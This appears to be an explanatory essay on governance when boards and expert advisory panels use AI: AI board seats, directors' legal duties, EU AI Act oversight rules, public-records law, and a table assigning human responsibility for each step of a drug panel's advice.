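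That was still its status when Birchall wrote in November 2026, but the fund is now changing. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that investigators detained the fund's chief executive on 11 November on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and that in December the president ordered reform proposals within a month. Smolina doesn't link the case to SKAI, and it is uncertain how the reform will affect SKAI's seat.

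A board that insists on giving an AI a vote can limit the damage by tallying each decision twice, once with the AI's vote and once without it. Suppose seven human directors split four to three in favour of a purchase. If the AI votes against it, the result is a tie, and software has blocked a majority of the people who are legally responsible. The board should let the human result stand, check that it had a quorum without the AI, and record who operated the system.

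### What company directors can and can't hand over

Most boards use AI less conspicuously, and often without a formal policy. Birchall describes directors who use it to summarise papers, tidy minutes and rehearse difficult discussions. Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks an AI to argue against every deal. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job, in effect giving the AI a casting vote.

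Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors and senior executives, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep making. Although the company sells AI software to boards, its chief executive, Pippa Begg, calls a formal vote for an AI "a dangerous leap".

Directors' duties support the same conclusion. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice, including from a machine, but they must make the decision themselves. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors must be natural persons. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, but it refers to the competence of a "person", so it is doubtful whether a model counts.

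An Australian case from before language models, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), shows what a court may expect of directors. The directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed about two billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, and the board papers were very long. The judge held that directors had to read and understand the accounts themselves, and that a board can control how much information it receives. A director who read only an AI summary would have an even weaker excuse, because no auditor would have signed the summary.

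Giving the AI an observer's seat avoids some of these problems. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi created one for an AI called Aiden Insight, which Ospanov says follows live discussions and offers data and recommendations. The AI can still influence the directors, but they alone answer for the vote. Members of a public advisory panel usually don't have directors' legal duties, so the panel has to write duties for them.

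### Oversight and disclosure in public law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rule on oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

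These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. A general language model that summarises a drug file for a panel probably falls outside the high-risk category, so the panel would have to adopt the standard voluntarily. The panel should also require more than awareness, since AI training didn't fully protect physicians from planted errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

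In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most outside committees that advise federal agencies. Their meetings must generally be open, with detailed minutes, and the public can inspect their reports, drafts and working papers, with some exemptions. The act normally reserves the final decision for the president or a federal officer. The act predates language models, but its wording seems to cover a model-written summary that an agency gives to the whole committee. It is less clear whether it covers a member's private exchange with an AI assistant.

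Officials shouldn't count on such exchanges staying private. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. A panel should decide in advance which exchanges belong in its files. A sensible rule is to keep any that changed a member's judgment or supplied wording for the report.

### Who owns each step

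Responsibility for the drug panel could be divided as follows. Each row needs one named person, who must accept the role before work begins and be able to refuse what they are handed.

| Step | Who answers for it | What the provenance record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The official who commissions the advice | The original wording, every change and who asked for it |
| Choice of model | The convenor | The models considered, their test results and the version chosen |
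| Running the model | The secretary | The prompt, files, settings and all outputs, with times |
| Each judgment | The member who gives it | The sealed and revised answers, with reasons |
| Draft | The chair | The source of each passage, edits, and dissenters' approval of their statements |
| Decision | The regulator's named decision-maker | The advice received, the value premise chosen and the reasons for following or rejecting the advice |

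The model has no row of its own. Its output stays labelled as the model's until a member adopts it, and that member then answers for it. The secretary answers for running the model as instructed, not for whether the model's medical claims are true. The contract should require the supplier to keep the chosen version available and to report known faults.

The chair may delegate checking a draft but must name who checks each part. On the drug panel, the liver specialist could check the liver passages and the statistician the trial results. If nobody is competent to check a passage, it shouldn't go into the report.

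The record has to be complete before anyone knows there is a problem. Deloitte Australia agreed in 2025 to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. It disclosed that it had used a language model only in the corrected version. To prevent such late disclosure, the secretary can log each stage as it happens, add corrections without deleting the original entries, and send a copy to someone outside the panel.

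Detailed logging may also make members write less frankly if they expect their notes to appear in a newspaper. To reduce this risk, the secretary can store names separately from judgments and publish the judgments under numbers, which an inquiry with legal powers can still match to names. The log only needs to cover passages that could change the advice if they were wrong.

With such a record, the inquiry into the liver failures could trace "mild and reversible" to a summary the model wrote the night before the meeting, when it was prompted for the main safety findings in one page. A cardiologist adopted the phrase the next morning, citing only the summary. The chair had assigned nobody to check the liver passages. The inquiry could then question the cardiologist and the chair about their own parts in the advice, and neither could answer by blaming the model.
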